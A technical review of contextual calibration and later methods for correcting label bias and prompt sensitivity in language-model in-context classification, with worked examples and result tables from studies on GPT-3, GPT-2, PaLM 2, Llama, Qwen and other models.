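Contextual calibration raised GPT-3's classification accuracy in 43 of the 48 combinations of dataset, model size and number of examples, left it unchanged in one, and lowered it by less than a point in four. The abstract gives the largest gain as 30.0 points, but the gain on DBPedia with no examples was 37.7. On AGNews with no examples, the calibrated 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 19.3 points higher than the uncalibrated 175-billion-parameter one, so bias accounted for part of the apparent difference in ability.

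The method helped little where the large model was already right 95% of the time, or on RTE, where that model was close to chance. The large model's average gain over the six datasets was 16.6 points with no examples and 5.9 with eight. The small model's was 8.9 points with no examples and about 14 with one, four or eight.

Higher accuracy didn't always mean less variation between sets of examples. The standard deviation fell in 16 of 18 cases with the large model, but in only 8 of 18 with the small one. A standard deviation estimated from five sets is typically off by about a third, so any single case is weak evidence, but the contrast between the two models is fairly clear. In some of the small model's cases, uncorrected accuracy was so close to chance that it had little room to vary.

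Zhao and colleagues also write that the correction usually removed the drop in accuracy from adding a first example. Their figures for the small model only partly support this. On DBPedia, the drop of 10.1 points became a gain of 22.9. On AGNews, the drop shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, but on CB it grew from 10.8 to 17.0.

GPT-2's accuracy rose in 19 of 24 classification cases and fell in the other five, all with zero or one example in the prompt. The worst drop was on CB, where the corrected score of 17.9% was well below chance for three possible answers. The smaller drops may not mean much. The code that Zhao and Wallace published with the paper, *few shot learning*, repeats the GPT-2 tests on samples of 300 items, where one percentage point is three items. The code comes with a warning that reruns will differ slightly from the published numbers because they draw different examples.

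### Formats, dummy inputs and the best possible correction

To test the effect of format, Zhao and colleagues kept the examples fixed and varied the prompt across their 15 formats for SST-2. Calibration raised average and worst accuracy and reduced the variation between formats. It also raised average and worst scores across paraphrased prompts for three kinds of fact in LAMA, such as a person's place of birth, but the paper reports reduced variation only for SST-2. This difference makes sense because many of the SST-2 formats use different label names, such as "good" and "bad" or "5" and "0", and each pair has its own bias to correct.

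A broader test gave less favourable results. In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) compared contextual calibration with ordinary scoring and with the Channel method, which picks the label that makes the text most probable. They used four classification datasets, random templates and two examples per prompt. Contextual calibration most often had the highest average accuracy, but it was more sensitive to the template than Channel was. For some models and datasets, its range of scores also overlapped substantially with that of ordinary scoring, so a well-chosen template without calibration could do as well as a typical template with it.

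Zhao and colleagues write that their method raises the accuracy of good, average and bad prompts and narrows the gaps between their accuracies, which reduces the need to search for a good prompt but doesn't eliminate it.

The choice of dummy input also affects how much calibration improves accuracy. Zhao and colleagues compared several inputs on AGNews with no examples, where uncorrected accuracy was 48.5%, and on SST-2 with one example, where it was 66.5%. The table shows how many percentage points each input added.

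| Dummy input | Gain on AGNews | Gain on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string | 18.0 | 12.5 |
| Empty string | 16.2 | 6.4 |
| "N/A" | 16.0 | 7.7 |
| A string of random letters | 16.0 | 12.8 |
| "[MASK]" | 15.3 | 8.0 |
| "the man." | 13.5 | 12.9 |
| "the" | 10.5 | 2.6 |
| "abc" | 8.8 | 11.0 |

Every dummy input improved on the uncorrected score, but the best and worst were about ten points apart on both datasets, so the correction is itself sensitive to the choice of dummy input. Zhao and colleagues chose the average of three dummy inputs because it worked best on AGNews, then used it everywhere. This slightly favours the AGNews results, though the average beat "N/A" alone by only two points there.

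"Calibrate Before Use" also compares contextual calibration with an "oracle", which uses labelled data to find the best diagonal matrix *W*. On AGNews with the largest GPT-3, contextual calibration came close to the oracle's accuracy without using any labels. This is good evidence that the dummy inputs gave an accurate estimate of the bias on that dataset. A more flexible correction might still have done better, because the oracle too could only multiply each label's probability by a constant.

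### What a full correction would need

*Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* derives the complete correction from Bayes' rule. For two labels, it amounts to

true log-odds = model's log-odds − label bias + log(share of Positive / share of Negative) + text term

The log-odds is the logarithm of P(Positive)/P(Negative). The label bias is the log-odds the model would give from the prompt alone, and the shares are the labels' true frequencies. The text term depends on the review and corrects any error in the model's estimate of how well the review fits each label.

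Contextual calibration uses the dummy inputs to estimate the label bias and sets the last two terms to zero. It can therefore fail if the dummy inputs give a poor estimate, if the labels aren't equally common, or if the error varies between inputs.

### When the dummy input misleads

A model may associate a dummy input with a label, even though the input is meant to have no content. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* that calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" left it leaning towards Positive on three sentiment datasets, and that a longer string of "N/A" made this worse. Random English words did not have this effect. Presumably the model associates "N/A" with negative text, so calibration corrects for a bias against Positive that real reviews don't cause.

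Tasks that compare two texts cause a different problem, because the tester puts "N/A" in both places. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) suggest that a model then treats the second "N/A" as following from the first, since they are identical. The correction would then penalize that answer on every real pair. They tested two of Google's PaLM 2 models on 13 tasks, with one example per label.

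| Task | Small model, before | Small model, after | Large model, before | Large model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.6% | 95.5% | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?) | 81.2% | 56.9% | 64.7% | 69.7% |
| CB | 45.7% | 29.6% | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Average of 13 tasks | 66.2% | 62.4% | 75.2% | 77.8% |

The correction helped the small model on only four of the 13 tasks and the large model on nine. Zhou and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their explanation would also account for GPT-2's collapse on CB. Their explanation can't be complete, though, because the large model gained five points on QNLI with the same kind of dummy input.

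A dummy input can also miss a bias that real inputs cause. Fei and colleagues tested GPT-J on a collection of tweets, about half of them hate speech. The model showed no preference for either label when given random English words, but the probability of "hate" rose to 0.95 when the random words came from the tweets. The dataset's vocabulary was enough to produce the bias, and "N/A" contains none of that vocabulary.

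On this and two similar tweet datasets, contextual calibration with no examples in the prompt lowered GPT-J's average F1 score across classes from 56.0 to 30.9. The corrected model did no better than one that always gives the same answer, which would score 33.3 on two equally common classes. With eight examples, GPT-J lost only 2.4 points and GPT-3 gained 2.4.

A more recent test suggests that dummy inputs often reveal the direction of a bias but not its full size. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) gave five models balanced sets of eight examples and varied the label names. Some names, such as "circle" and "square", were unrelated to the task. Two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, write from left to right. The other three are diffusion models, which fill in masked text over several steps. In 45 of 86 combinations of model and label names,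 the model gave nearly the same answer whatever the input.

Contextual calibration with Zhao and colleagues' three dummy inputs fixed 16 of these 45 cases and broke two of the 41 healthy ones. It fixed 10 of 19 cases for the two left-to-right models and 6 of 26 for the diffusion models. Some of the label names were deliberately odd, so these rates don't predict how often the method would work on an ordinary task.

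The correction tends to fail when the dummy's log-odds are much smaller than the average across the test inputs. Dividing by the dummy probabilities subtracts the dummy's log-odds from each input's log-odds. If the average is 6 and the dummy's is 3, the correction leaves an average of 3, which still favours the same label by about 20 to 1. Guo and Yuan found that, among the 38 most severe cases, the correction never worked when the dummy's log-odds were less than 55% of the average, and worked in four of five cases when they were at least 80%.

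Subtracting the average log-odds across the test inputs restored a balanced mix of answers in all 45 cases and good accuracy in 36. So a single shift was usually the right kind of correction, but the shift estimated from the dummy inputs was the wrong size.

### When a fair model wouldn't be indifferent

The method also assumes that an unbiased model would give every label the same probability when the input has no content, such as "N/A", as *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* notes. This is reasonable when the labels are Positive and Negative. But *LAMPO* (2024) points out that "N/A" is correctly labeled neutral when "Neutral" is an option, and not hateful when the task is to detect hate speech.

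Suppose an unbiased model gives the dummy input "N/A" a 60% probability of being Neutral and 20% each of being Positive and Negative. It gives a mild review 50% Neutral, 30% Positive and 20% Negative. Dividing by the dummy probabilities gives 0.83, 1.5 and 1.0, so the correction changes a sensible answer of Neutral to Positive. A dummy input can't be used to distinguish a bias towards Neutral from a reasonable judgment that "N/A" is neutral, because both produce the same probabilities.

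Unequal classes cause a similar error, but it is easier to fix if the tester knows roughly how common each label is. Suppose 10% of the posts on a forum are abusive, and the model gives the dummy inputs a 30% probability of "abusive". If it gives a post a 40% probability, calibration produces scores of 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for "abusive" and 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for "harmless", so the answer is "abusive". Multiplying these scores by the real shares, 0.1 and 0.9, gives 0.13 and 0.77, which changes the answer to "harmless". A moderator may still want to flag the post because missing abuse is more harmful than flagging a harmless post, but it is better to make that choice openly than to have it result from calibration by accident.

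### When one correction doesn't fit every input

Even a perfect estimate of the average bias can be wrong for particular inputs. Fei and colleagues compared the longest tenth of the texts in their 24 datasets with the shortest tenth, using random English words as the dummy input. Calibration worked better with long dummy inputs for the long texts and with short ones for the short texts. The bias seems to depend partly on the length of the input, so a correction measured on three very short strings may suit a tweet better than a news article.

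The correction only shifts the threshold, so it can't help a model whose probabilities rank the inputs badly. This was the problem in nine of Guo and Yuan's 45 cases. Balancing the mix of answers didn't restore accuracy in those cases because the model's log-odds contained no useful information about the inputs.

A tester can catch many of these failures before relying on the correction. Without any labels, the tester can count how often the model gives each answer to a few hundred real inputs, before and after calibration, and compare the counts with a rough estimate of the true mix. On the hate speech dataset, GPT-J labelled most tweets as hateful even after calibration, although about half were harmless. With 100 labelled items, the tester can also compare accuracy before and after calibration. This would expose a loss as large as GPT-2's 27 points on CB, but it wouldn't reliably detect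 a change of two or three points.

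## Later corrections, and what to do without answer probabilities

Since 2021, researchers have tried to replace the weakest parts of contextual calibration, starting with the dummy input. Most of their methods still need the probability of each answer, so they work with open models but not with commercial services that return only text. Users of those services have to choose better examples, combine several prompts or find a wording that gives more consistent results.

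### Estimating the bias from real inputs

Han, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, dropped the dummy input and looked for patterns in a model's answers to real, unlabelled inputs. Suppose a prompt leads a model to give typical negative reviews a 62% probability of being Positive, and typical positive reviews 80%. The usual rule labels both kinds Positive, but the two groups are still easy to tell apart. Prototypical calibration finds them in four steps:

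1. Record the log-probability of every label for a small set of unlabelled inputs.
2. Fit a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters to these numbers, with one cluster per label.
3. Match clusters to labels so that the clusters' average log-probabilities for their own labels have the highest possible sum.
4. Give each new input the label of the cluster that makes its log-probabilities most likely.

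In the example, calling the 80% group Positive and the 62% group Negative gives a sum of ln 0.80 + ln 0.38 = −1.19. Swapping the labels gives ln 0.62 + ln 0.20 = −2.09, so the method chooses the first option. The fit depends on a random starting point, so Han and colleagues repeat it 100 times and keep the fit with the highest sum.

Across nine datasets and five models, the method raised accuracy by an average of 13 points over uncorrected answers and 6 points over contextual calibration. For GPT-2 XL with eight examples, accuracy on AGNews was 42.9% without correction, 55.9% with contextual calibration and 75.5% with prototypical calibration. But on TREC, where the task is to sort questions by type, the method lowered the accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter model Bloom from 59.0% to 52.9% when the prompt had no examples. The method also assumes that the clusters correspond to the labels.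 If a model's probabilities depend more on the length of a review than on its sentiment, the clusters may separate long reviews from short ones.

In 2023, Fei and colleagues changed the contents of the dummy input. Their method, domain-context calibration, uses dummy texts about as long as a typical input, made of random words from the task's unlabelled texts. The tester averages the label probabilities over several dummy texts, then divides the probabilities for each real input by those averages, as in contextual calibration. Unlike "N/A", these texts should capture the bias that the vocabulary of the hate speech tweets caused in GPT-J. But random words can contain real evidence. Slurs suggest hate speech in any order, so the correction may remove some of the evidence the model needs.

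Zhou and colleagues removed the dummy input altogether in the same year. Batch calibration treats a model's average answer over a batch of *M* real inputs as its bias. In logarithmic form, the score of label *y* for input *x* is

score(*y*) = log P(*y* | *x*) − (1/*M*) Σ log P(*y* | *xᵢ*)

Guo and Yuan point out that several of these methods apply the same rule when there are two labels. The methods answer Positive if the input's log-odds exceed a threshold, and they differ only in where the threshold comes from.

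| Method | Threshold for the log-odds |
|---|---|
| No correction | Zero |
| Contextual calibration | Log-odds for "N/A" and similar inputs |
| Domain-context calibration | Log-odds for random words from the task's texts |
| Batch calibration | Average log-odds of the real inputs |

Batch calibration solves the problem of unrepresentative dummy inputs but makes unequal classes a bigger problem. Suppose an unbiased model gives negative reviews log-odds of −2 for Positive and positive reviews +2, and 90% of the reviews are negative. The average is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.6, which batch calibration treats as a bias towards Negative and subtracts from every score. A mildly negative review with log-odds of −1, or a 27% probability of being Positive, then scores +0.6 and is labelled Positive.

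Batch calibration also needs a batch of inputs to average over. A service that handles one request at a time can use the average from earlier inputs instead, but only as long as the mix of inputs stays the same.

### Option positions, changing examples and long labels

In multiple-choice questions, a model may favour the letter A whichever option it stands for. Contextual calibration has no natural dummy input for this case, because replacing the options with "N/A" leaves nothing to choose between. Sadrieh explains that PriDe, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the bias towards each letter by reordering the options in a few questions, and then removes it.

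On a question with two options, a model gives A 70% and B 30%. After the options trade places, it gives A 60% and B 40%. Each option has now appeared under each letter once, so averaging each letter's log-probabilities cancels the effect of the options' content. The result is √(0.7 × 0.6) = 0.65 for A and √(0.3 × 0.4) = 0.35 for B, a bias of about 65 to 35 towards A. On another question, the model gives A 60% and B 40%. Dividing by the bias gives 0.92 and 1.15, so the corrected answer is B. Only the first few questions need their options reordered, so the method adds little computation, but it assumes that the bias is the same for the rest.

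*Surprise calibration* deals with prompts whose examples change from one input to the next. Many systems search a collection for examples that resemble each input, so the labels in the prompt vary, and the bias varies with them. Repeating contextual calibration for every input would take three dummy runs each time. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* instead predicts the bias from how unexpected each example's label was:

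surprise = −log P(correct label | example's text and all earlier examples)

The surprise is 0.11 if a model gave the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. On four datasets, more surprising examples moved the model's bias further towards their label. The method records the surprise for each example's correct label and the log-probabilities of the other labels. A small neural network takes these numbers as input, in order, and produces an adjustment *a*(*y*) for each label, which the method adds to log P(*y* | *x*).

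The correction raised average accuracy on eight datasets by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5 3B and 3.5 for Qwen2.5 7B. Unlike the methods from 2022 and 2023, it needs labelled data to train the network, so it is mainly useful to someone who has a few hundred labelled items and retrieves new examples for every input.

The same experiments showed an anti-recency bias, in which answers moved away from the labels the model had seen last. Guo and Yuan saw a similar reversal in some models when Positive and Negative examples alternated. So the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3 doesn't hold for every newer model, and arranging the examples to counteract it could make things worse.

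Long label names need another correction, because contextual calibration works badly when a label's probability is a product of several token probabilities. Suppose a text makes each token of a five-token label twice as likely as the dummy input does, and a one-token label three times as likely. Contextual calibration then scores the long label 2⁵ = 32 and the short one 3, although the text favours the short one more per token.

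*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* proposes normalized contextual calibration, which takes the *n*th root of the probability of a label with *n* tokens, both for the real input and for the dummy, before dividing:

score(*y*) = P(*y* | *x*)^(1/*n*) / P(*y* | dummy)^(1/*n*)

The long label's score falls from 32 to 2, so the short label now scores higher. On eight datasets with labels of different lengths, Llama 3.1 8B with five examples in the prompt had an average F1 score of 54.2 without correction, 15.4 with ordinary contextual calibration and 63.5 with the normalized version.

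The gain was largest on tasks with many labels, but scores fell on two tasks with few labels, from 83.8 to 78.0 on AG News (four labels) and from 42.3 to 38.2 on the sentiment dataset SST-5 (five labels). The paper's explanation is that five examples already show the model every label in these two tasks, so the correction adjusts answers that didn't need it.

### Which corrections hold up

Researchers who introduce these methods also choose the tests, so independent comparisons are more informative. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of making models less sensitive to format on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The comparison covered eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, none larger than nine billion parameters. For each task, all prompts contained the same two examples, and the format varied among ten options.

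The table shows how many models had a significantly smaller spread with each method than with an ordinary prompt. It also shows average ranks for answer quality (1 is best). It includes four of the five ranked approaches.

| Method | Models with a smaller spread | Rank, original tasks | Rank, 90% of items in one class | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | | 2.9 | 2.7 | None |
| Batch calibration | 6 of 8 | 2.6 | 3.2 | Almost none |
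| Averaging over templates | 4 of 8 | 3.5 | 3.3 | One run per template |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | 1 of 8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | Labelled data and training |

The remaining approach, sensitivity-aware decoding, replaces random tokens in the input and penalizes answers that change as a result. It takes several runs per input and ranked last in both settings.

Batch calibration clearly offered the best balance of accuracy and effort on the original tasks. It raised average accuracy for all eight models and needed neither labels nor training. But when the researchers removed items until 90% of those left belonged to one class, it did worse than no correction, as the example with mostly negative reviews suggests. Someone who expects 5% of transactions to be fraudulent should adjust for that share before using it.

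Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, got less encouraging results when they used language models to find faults in computer systems. Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral Small 22B classified sets of five system-log lines as anomalous or normal. Half of the sets were anomalous. The researchers flagged a combination of model, dataset and prompt if it labelled fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the sets as anomalous.

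| Prompt | Flagged, no correction | Flagged, contextual calibration | Flagged, batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed examples | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three similar past cases | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Neither correction made much difference overall, and contextual calibration harmed two combinations that had been fine. Batch calibration's failure is surprising, because the classes were balanced and the method is meant to centre the answers. It may have failed because centring scores on their average doesn't guarantee an even split. If nine cases have log-odds of +1 and one has −9, the average is zero, but the model still labels 90% of the cases as anomalies. The median would be a safer threshold for such skewed scores, at least when the classes are equally common.

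Corrections for label bias also did not reduce a different kind of instability. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models rate texts on ordered scales, such as 1 for very negative to 5 for very positive. They then reversed the numbering in both the instruction and the examples, and counted how often the meaning of the rating changed. Across ten commercial and open models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 8.5% and 19.5% of ratings changed at temperature zero. At a temperature of 0.7, reversing the scale changed 10.0% of GPT-5.4's ratings, while 5.0% changed between two runs of the same prompt. For four of the ten models, the effect of the reversal could not be distinguished from such chance variation.

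The researchers tested the corrections on Qwen3 8B. Contextual calibration increased the share of changed ratings by 3.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.9. PriDe changed both by less than a point. A constant preference for one number would cause exactly this kind of flip, so a correction that had measured such a preference accurately should have reduced them. Either it measured the wrong thing or the flips have another cause. (The differences are also small for datasets with 200 test items each.)

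A prompt format that had the model compare items within a list did much better, reducing the share of changed ratings by 18.1 points and lowering accuracy by 0.7 points. However, Wang and colleagues didn't find that its benefits carried over evenly to other models and kinds of reordering.

Guo and Yuan found that batch calibration can also balance a model's answers without making them accurate. They studied collapsed cases, in which a model gives nearly the same answer to every input. On three new pairs of label names, batch calibration restored balance in all 298 collapsed cases, but accuracy recovered in only 207. Domain-context calibration fixed 16 of the original 45 cases, no more than contextual calibration did. Length-normalized scoring fixed none of the 15 collapsed cases where they tried it, some of which used labels of equal length and so had no length bias to remove.

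Contextual calibration could also stop working as the prompt grew. For the diffusion model LLaDA, it kept "positive" and "negative" answers balanced with up to 16 examples, but with 24 the model always answered "positive". As examples were added, the actual bias grew faster than the bias measured with the dummy input.

For the three diffusion models, Guo and Yuan also applied the contextual correction at every step of filling in an answer, instead of once to the final probabilities. This fixed a few cases, such as LLaDA's preference for "positive", but left the most biased label pairs unchanged and sometimes overcorrected cases that had been fine.

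When answer probabilities are available and the classes are roughly balanced, batch calibration is the best of these methods to try first. The tester should still check its results on a small labelled sample.

### When a model returns only text

A tester can't apply these corrections without access to the model's answer probabilities. According to Chlenski and colleagues (2026), the Claude and GPT-5 families didn't provide them. Access can differ between models from one provider and change with a new release, so the exact model is worth checking before planning a test. The simplest check is to request log-probabilities and see whether the response includes every label name. A service that returns only the few most likely tokens may leave out a label.

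In principle, a tester can estimate the probabilities by repeating the prompt. If the model answers Positive in 62 of 100 runs, the estimate is 62%, with a standard error of about five percentage points. But the correction requires a probability for each real input as well as for the dummy input, so 1,000 reviews would take 100,000 runs.

Models that reason before answering cause a more basic problem. Suppose a model writes a paragraph that concludes a review is favourable, then gives Positive a probability of 99.9%. The dummy input in Zhao and colleagues' example would divide the odds by 1.62, which lowers that probability to 99.8% and changes nothing. By then the reasoning has settled the answer, and any bias has already affected the reasoning. The probability that would need correcting is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

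P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*r* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *r*)

where *r* is one possible chain of reasoning. A single run reveals only one term of this sum. The dummy input doesn't help either, because a model that reasons about "N/A" is likely to remark that there is no review.

Reasoning alone doesn't remove the instability. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the reasoning version of Qwen3 8B was three points more accurate than the ordinary version and much less sensitive to the position of examples in the prompt. But reversing the scale changed its ratings more often, at a rate 9.4 points higher than for the ordinary version.

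The method also fails on free-text answers, because they don't come from a fixed list of labels. One workaround is to let the model write freely and match its reply to the closest permitted label by embedding similarity. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* tested this with examples chosen for their similarity to the input. With Llama 3.1 8B, this workaround scored 53.4, slightly below the 54.2 for uncorrected probabilities. The paper notes that the replies can't be calibrated, because there are no label probabilities to correct.

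Written answers can also depend more on format than probabilities do. When Seleznyov and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation of its accuracy across formats was about 1.5 points when they compared label probabilities and 16 points when the model wrote its answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were about 3 and 5.5. Written answers had to match exactly after some tidying, so part of the extra variation probably comes from the scoring.

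### Better examples and label names

Balancing the labels of the examples takes no extra computation and removes the cause of majority label bias. Shuffling the examples again for each input prevents one bad order from affecting the whole test, though the order still has an effect. The tester should fix the random seed so that others can repeat the result.

Neither step is enough when a model strongly prefers one label name. Guo and Yuan used balanced examples in four arrangements, one of them random. In every arrangement, Qwen3.5 9B still answered "unsafe" at least 97% of the time on a safety task where half of the correct answers were "safe". With weaker preferences, the order could reverse the bias. Three of the five models nearly always answered "ancient" when the labels "ancient" and "modern" alternated, but all five mostly answered "modern" when the same examples were grouped by label.

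Changing the label names can help more. Guo and Yuan replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" on a set of film reviews with other pairs of opposites. With eight alternating examples, Llama 3 8B answered "positive" 91% of the time under the original names. With "strong" and "weak", it answered "strong" 59% of the time. That was the only one of the 20 pairs that worked for all five models. With "quiet" and "loud", it always answered "quiet". The most natural names aren't always the best, and counting the answers to 100 or so inputs is enough to show which names skew them badly.

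The position of the examples matters too. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 61.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings changed across three placements of the examples, and its accuracy fell by 26 points when the examples came after the text to be rated. Putting them before the text avoids that loss.

Examples that resemble the input may be the most effective remedy that doesn't require answer probabilities. For each new case, Patel and colleagues found the three most similar cases in a collection of past ones and put them in the prompt with their correct labels. They also tried this with Claude Haiku 4.5, in a single run of 600 cases. Without examples, the model classified 92% of the cases from one dataset and 11% of those from another as anomalies, although half the cases in each dataset were anomalies. With similar cases in the prompt, these shares changed to 57% and 24%. The overall F1 score rose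 from 0.566 to 0.695, and the price per 1,000 cases rose from $0.94 to $2.15.

Part of this gain may come from near-copies. The search excluded the case itself, but system logs are repetitive, so the most similar past case may be almost identical and have the same label. That is a legitimate advantage if new faults resemble old ones, but it won't help with a fault nobody has seen before.

### Combining several templates

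Template averaging runs each input through several templates and averages the label probabilities. Voronov and colleagues proposed it in the 2024 study that compared calibration methods across formats. The average should be steadier than any single result, but when Seleznyov and colleagues looked into the method's lower accuracy, they found that one bad template can spoil the result. Suppose three templates give probabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60 to the right answer, and a fourth gives it 0.02. The average is 0.44, so with two labels the combined answer is wrong.

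A majority vote gets this case right by three to one, and it needs only the written answers. However, it ignores the model's confidence, so it picks the wrong answer when the model gives that answer with low confidence under most templates and the right answer with high confidence under one. As with averaging, using four templates takes four times as many model calls as using one.

A vote can also combine different orders of the examples or answer options. Wang and colleagues averaged Qwen3 8B's predictions over label orders and, separately, over example orders, and accuracy fell by 1.1 and 0.4 points, respectively. Combining orders makes the answer depend less on an arbitrary choice, but it may not improve accuracy.

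For important decisions, a company could run two templates on every case and have a person review those where the answers conflict. This takes fewer model calls than a vote across many templates, and it focuses human review on the cases where the wording changes the answer.

### Choosing steadier prompts

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, argue that the prompts with the best results are also the steadiest. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as writing code, stories and calculations, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each, for a total of 132,000 prompts. Qwen-plus answered them, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. The researchers then compared the average score of each group of 11 prompts with its standard deviation and fitted a line:

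average score = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation

The line accounts for 70% of the differences in average score. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but much of it may be arithmetic. If all 11 variants score 90, the average is 90 and the standard deviation is zero. If one of them scores 30 instead, the average drops to 84.5 and the standard deviation rises to about 17. Any occasional failure lowers the average and raises the standard deviation, which is the same pattern the scaling law describes.

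The comparison is also between different instructions. Easy requests get high scores in every wording, while hard ones get lower and more variable scores. This doesn't show that the better of two wordings for the *same* task is also the steadier one. Some variants also deliberately made the request vaguer or added unrelated background, so they tested more than wording.

The second part of the study is closer to a usable method. Instructions with high, stable scores tended to contain technical terms and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". Xie and colleagues built a program that adds such phrases to a prompt, for instance turning a vague request to check inputs into "Validate function parameters". It reduced the variability of code-generation scores by 40.7%, while the average stayed steady or improved. Part of that gain comes from making the request more specific, which is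 fine if that is what the user wanted. But adding "format as bullet points" to a request for a letter would make the replies more alike and less useful.

A tester can check both a prompt's accuracy and its sensitivity to wording by making about five small edits to each candidate and running all versions on the same items. If one candidate averages 82% with a standard deviation of four points across its edits, and another averages 81% with a standard deviation of one point, the second is usually the better choice for a prompt that several people will edit. The chosen prompt still needs to be checked on new items.

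### Training for robustness

Anyone who can train a model can try to make it less sensitive to prompt wording, most simply by training it on the same tasks in many wordings. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared several versions of this training on two small models (Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B) and two with eight billion parameters. They trained on 48 datasets, tested on 11 others with new kinds of task, and scored how much the answers overlapped with reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

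Training on several templates helped the small models most, especially when each training batch used only one template. For Llama 3.2 1B, the score with the worst template rose from 0.210 to 0.363. For Llama 3.1 8B, several methods lowered the worst score. With every method, a gap of 40% to 57% of performance remained between the best and worst templates.

Two more elaborate methods added little. Consistency training, called PPCL, penalizes the model for giving different answer probabilities under two wordings:

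loss = error with wording 1 + error with wording 2 + λ × difference between the two sets of probabilities

The other, CoIN, pulls together the internal states of prompts with the same meaning and pushes apart those of prompts that look similar but mean different things. If distance inside the model causes sensitivity, as Liu and Chu argue, this should work well. CoIN separated meanings clearly when Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the states at the answer, where the training had applied. The advantage nearly disappeared when they measured at the end of the prompt, before the model had seen an answer. PPCL had a similar problem. It made Llama models more consistent on familiar tasks, but they were no more consistent than others on new ones. The researchers recommend trying plain training on varied templates first.

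Seleznyov and colleagues also found that training improves accuracy more reliably than stability. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When the training data came from an unrelated source, accuracy fell below that of a model without LoRA training that had two examples in the prompt.

In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh looks for the cause in the training updates. Each template produces its own gradient, the list of changes to the model's weights that would reduce its error with that template. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs on 57% of the weights. That is less conflict than chance would produce, since five gradients with random signs would conflict on 94% of the weights. Still, averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size.

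Prompt-TIES, one of Sadrieh's methods, discards the smallest changes, finds the direction with the most support for each weight and averages only the changes in that direction. If three templates would change a weight by +3, +2 and −1, ordinary training uses the average, 1.33, while Prompt-TIES uses 2.5. On the two small models, Prompt-TIES roughly halved how much a single item's score varied between templates, but it somewhat reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B. It had no such advantage on the two larger models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA. It also barely improved the worst template's overall score.

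Consistent answers weren't always correct. Sadrieh examined six questions on which Llama 3.2 1B was especially inconsistent after ordinary multi-template training. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of the six the same way under every template, but one of those four answers was wrong.

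## Moving a prompt to another model

Someone who has found a good prompt for one model often has to use it on another, because the provider retires the first model or a cheaper one appears. Prompt transfer means using a prompt chosen for one model (the source) on a different one (the recipient). A transferred prompt can score higher than the recipient's starting prompt and still score well below the best prompt for that model, as in these invented scores.

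| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 68 | 65 |
| P1 | 80 | 62 |
| P2 | 74 | 70 |
| P3 | 71 | 73 |

P1 is model A's best prompt, but it lowers model B's score by three points. P2 raises B's score by five points, so it transfers, but P3 would raise it by eight. Someone who tried only P2 on B would see an improvement without learning that P3 scores three points higher. Most transfer studies compare the transferred prompt only with the starting prompt. To find out whether the transferred prompt is also the best one for the new model, a tester has to search for good prompts on that model too.

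### How much of the gain carries over

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, made both comparisons. Their prompt optimizer, GRACE, searches for better prompts automatically. A language model looks at items answered correctly and incorrectly with the current prompt and proposes a rewrite. GRACE keeps the rewrite only if it scores higher on a validation set. They optimized prompts for DeepSeek V3 on five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and ran those prompts unchanged on other models. They also optimized prompts directly for one of those models, GPT-4.1. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy.

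| Task | Starting prompt | Prompt made for DeepSeek V3 | Prompt made for GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 43.0% | 52.0% | 94.5% |
| Translation errors | 72.9% | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| Sarcasm | 93.7% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Film recommendations | 75.0% | 92.1% | 97.1% |
| Reasoning about beliefs | 87.0% | 82.5% | 96.5% |
| Average | 74.3% | 80.2% | 93.8% |

On average, the transferred prompts gained 5.9 points out of a possible 19.5. They had gained 16.7 points on DeepSeek V3, and they gained 7.2 on Llama 3.3 70B. The gains varied widely between tasks. The film prompt kept most of its benefit on GPT-4.1, while the prompt for reasoning about beliefs made results worse. The geometric shapes task accounts for 63% of the shortfall, and without it the transferred prompts achieved 45% of the possible gain instead of 30%.

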